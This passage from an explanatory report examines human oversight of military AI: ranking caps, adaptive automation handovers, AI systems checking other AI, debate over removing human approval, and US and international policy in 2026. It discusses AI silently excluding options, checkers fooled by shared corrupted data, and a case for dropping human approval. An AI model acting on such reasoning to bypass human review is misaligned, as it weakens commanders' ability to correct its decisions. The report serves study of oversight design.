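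Someone also has to decide which recommendations the cap excludes. If the AI ranks 240 recommendations and shows the top 56, it has decided by itself to leave out the other 184. An article in War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander ever sees. An opponent who understood the ranking could fill the 56 places with decoys.

### Shifting tasks with workload

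Adaptive automation moves tasks between people and machines as the workload changes. The warship's software might identify aircraft by itself when the screen is crowded and give the job back to the operator when it clears. The trigger can be the number of tracks, signs that the operator is struggling, or a request from the operator. In principle, the operator keeps practising in quiet periods and gets help in busy ones.

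The thesis *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* found that more time in manual control made little difference to situation awareness. But the experiment tested how much manual work people did, and a system that chose the right moment to hand work over might do better.

People need time to recover from each handover, as the driving studies showed. If an operator is confused for 15 seconds after each handover and the system makes one every two minutes, they spend an eighth of their time recovering. A single threshold makes handovers more frequent. If the software takes over whenever there are more than eight tracks, one aircraft flying in and out of range could switch it on and off repeatedly. Taking over at ten tracks and handing back at five would avoid that.

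Unexpected changes in who decides are more dangerous than frequent ones. The tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 case overlooked the Patriot batteries' automatic mode, even though the batteries had not switched to it by themselves. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon's interface should clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. This is harder when that division changes every few minutes. The National Academies committee asked researchers how best to help people understand changes in what an AI system is doing, and whether monitoring the operator's state improves an AI's performance.

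Another problem is that the software takes over when the most is happening and hands back control when things calm down, so the operator knows least about the busiest minutes, which may also have been the most important. Letting the operator decide when to hand over control prevents surprises, but an overloaded operator may not think to ask for help. The software could instead offer to take over and give a few seconds' notice.

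### Using one AI to check another

If people are too slow to check an AI system, another AI system could do it. War on the Rocks proposes a "live red team", an AI that keeps testing targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, targeting experts suggest a simpler version that would compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. The school in Minab had its own website, so even a crude check like this might have flagged it.

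Ramos describes a firefight in 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was closing in, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. The fire went to the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

The benefit depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose 12 of the 240 hourly recommendations are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good recommendations would send the operator about 22 items, or 17 minutes' work, and miss 1.2 errors. But if half of the errors come from an old database that the checker also uses, it may catch none of those. The operator would then receive only 17 items, so the hour would seem quieter, but the checker would miss 6.6 errors, more than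 five times as many.

An enemy can exploit the same weakness by corrupting the input data that two AI systems share, since the systems will still agree with each other. The National Academies committee warns of such attacks, which are harder to detect than attacks that shut a system down.

The best results for AI checking come from the cyber-security benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, where agents that challenged each other's decisions missed far fewer attacks than the older designs did. But the new design also differed from the older ones in other ways, so the whole difference can't be credited to checking.

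People still need to know what the checker looks at. Some Central Command staff apparently misjudged this with Maven. Even if the checker works, people may stop looking for themselves, as Bono's analysts seem to have done with emails the agent had cleared. An armed force could measure this dependence by planting errors that the checker will miss and counting how many the operators find. Giving operators a source that neither AI system uses would also help.

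### Is a human step worth the delay?

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that human approval can be a structural disadvantage. AI can cut the time needed to observe and interpret events almost to nothing, but as long as a person decides, the whole cycle runs at human speed. An opponent who removes the person will act many times faster. The article does not recommend removing people from every decision, and it accepts that they add value in planning, intelligence and logistics.

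Its best evidence is from cyber-security. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects less than an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. A defender whose AI has already written a repair may be attacked while the repair waits for approval.

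How much time removing the reviewer saves depends on how long the other steps take. If testing and installing a repair takes eight hours and reviewing it takes ten minutes, removing the reviewer saves 2% of the total time. If AI cuts testing and installation to two minutes, removing the reviewer saves 83%. Repairs are also good candidates for skipping approval because a defender can often undo a bad one.

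The Cipher Brief also argues that the human step may already exist in name only, because a person adds little without redoing the AI's work, and redoing it removes most of the reason for using the AI. This leaves out partial checks that use other information. For example, a reviewer who compares a proposed target with last week's satellite image might catch an important error without repeating the software's analysis. But the argument is hard to answer when the reviewer has ten seconds and sees only what the AI displays.

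A War on the Rocks article accepts much of this. It argues that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight and also get the full speed of AI, so they should redesign oversight. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. The article imagines an enemy commander, responsible for many deaths, in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be legal, but the commander is in secret ceasefire talks. The commander is also about to leave and may be impossible to find again. No formula can determine how much weight to give the talks, and someone has to be accountable for the decision.

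On this view, restraint is a military advantage as well as a moral duty, because it holds alliances together and keeps public support at home. AI could strengthen restraint by finding precedents, pointing out what allies would object to, and explaining the likely harm to civilians. The article acknowledges that questioning an AI's reasoning can use up the time the AI saved. It also relies on the figure of 86 seconds per target in Iran, which does not show how long reviews took.

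The Cipher Brief article has no measurements showing that human approval has lost a battle, and the War on the Rocks article has none showing that better oversight has won one. The case for removing approval is strongest where delay causes the harm and people can settle the rules beforehand, as in defence against missiles. It is weak for strikes on buildings, because buildings don't move and a check adds little time. If finding the target, flying there and releasing the weapon takes 20 minutes, a 45-second check adds less than 4% to that time.

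### Meaningful human control

Much of the international debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which grew out of concern about autonomous weapons. Madison and colleagues trace it to two premises. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not have enough control. The second premise in effect requires situation awareness. Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, made the same point to Congress in September, saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

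Governments disagree about what makes control meaningful. Some want people to oversee the use of force directly, while others would accept control through a system's programming, which could include outer-loop control. Madison and colleagues note that traditional forms of control may not be feasible in cyber warfare.

Madison and colleagues also describe how Army commanders control human subordinates, even though commanders can't follow every step their subordinates take either. Lawyers review the rules of engagement, planning documents set out who does what and when, and reports from the field show whether the plan is working. Madison and colleagues consider this control acceptable but not absolute. It can fail badly, as at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, where communication broke down and an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit. Subordinates at least share their commander's training and can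 ask what an order means, whereas an AI system may follow a badly worded limit exactly.

### Directive 3000.09 and the changes of 2026

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 uses a different phrase, requiring designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying the ambiguity over from the 2012 version.

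The directive sorts weapons into three groups: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the first roughly corresponds to a person in the loop and the second to a person on the loop. Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further human input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or setting requires a new review.

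Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need this review if they attack objects and not people. This exemption resembles sorting decisions by urgency and harm, except that officials sort whole weapon systems long before anyone uses them.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It therefore largely excludes cyber-defence, where, according to The Cipher Brief, the pressure to remove people is greatest. It may also exclude software that only ranks targets or drafts plans, even if the person who approves the strike has no other source of information.

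Several documents put the directive's future in doubt during 2026:

- **January.** A Pentagon memo called for much faster adoption of AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says it "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. But Oliverio still described the directive's requirement as current in September.
- **April.** The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV, the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.
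- **June.** The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed, which is close to outer-loop control. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, worried that a rushed update could shorten testing or restrict human judgement.

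The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version seems to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have written one.

Congress may define what counts as human judgement. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, adequate monitoring data and records of how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also set up a store of data on failures and near misses, which could supply some of the error rates that accident inquiries can't. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, the clearest example of a decision that has to wait for a person. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two thirds the funding for the office that would test these systems, and negotiators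 were still working on the final bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* appeared. A smaller safeguard, already law, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives the directive, and to explain why, according to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

International rules are further off. In November 2026, more than 120 countries met in Geneva to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and any agreement needed everyone's consent. Mother Jones reports that the countries gave themselves two more years to draw up proposals, which may not be binding.
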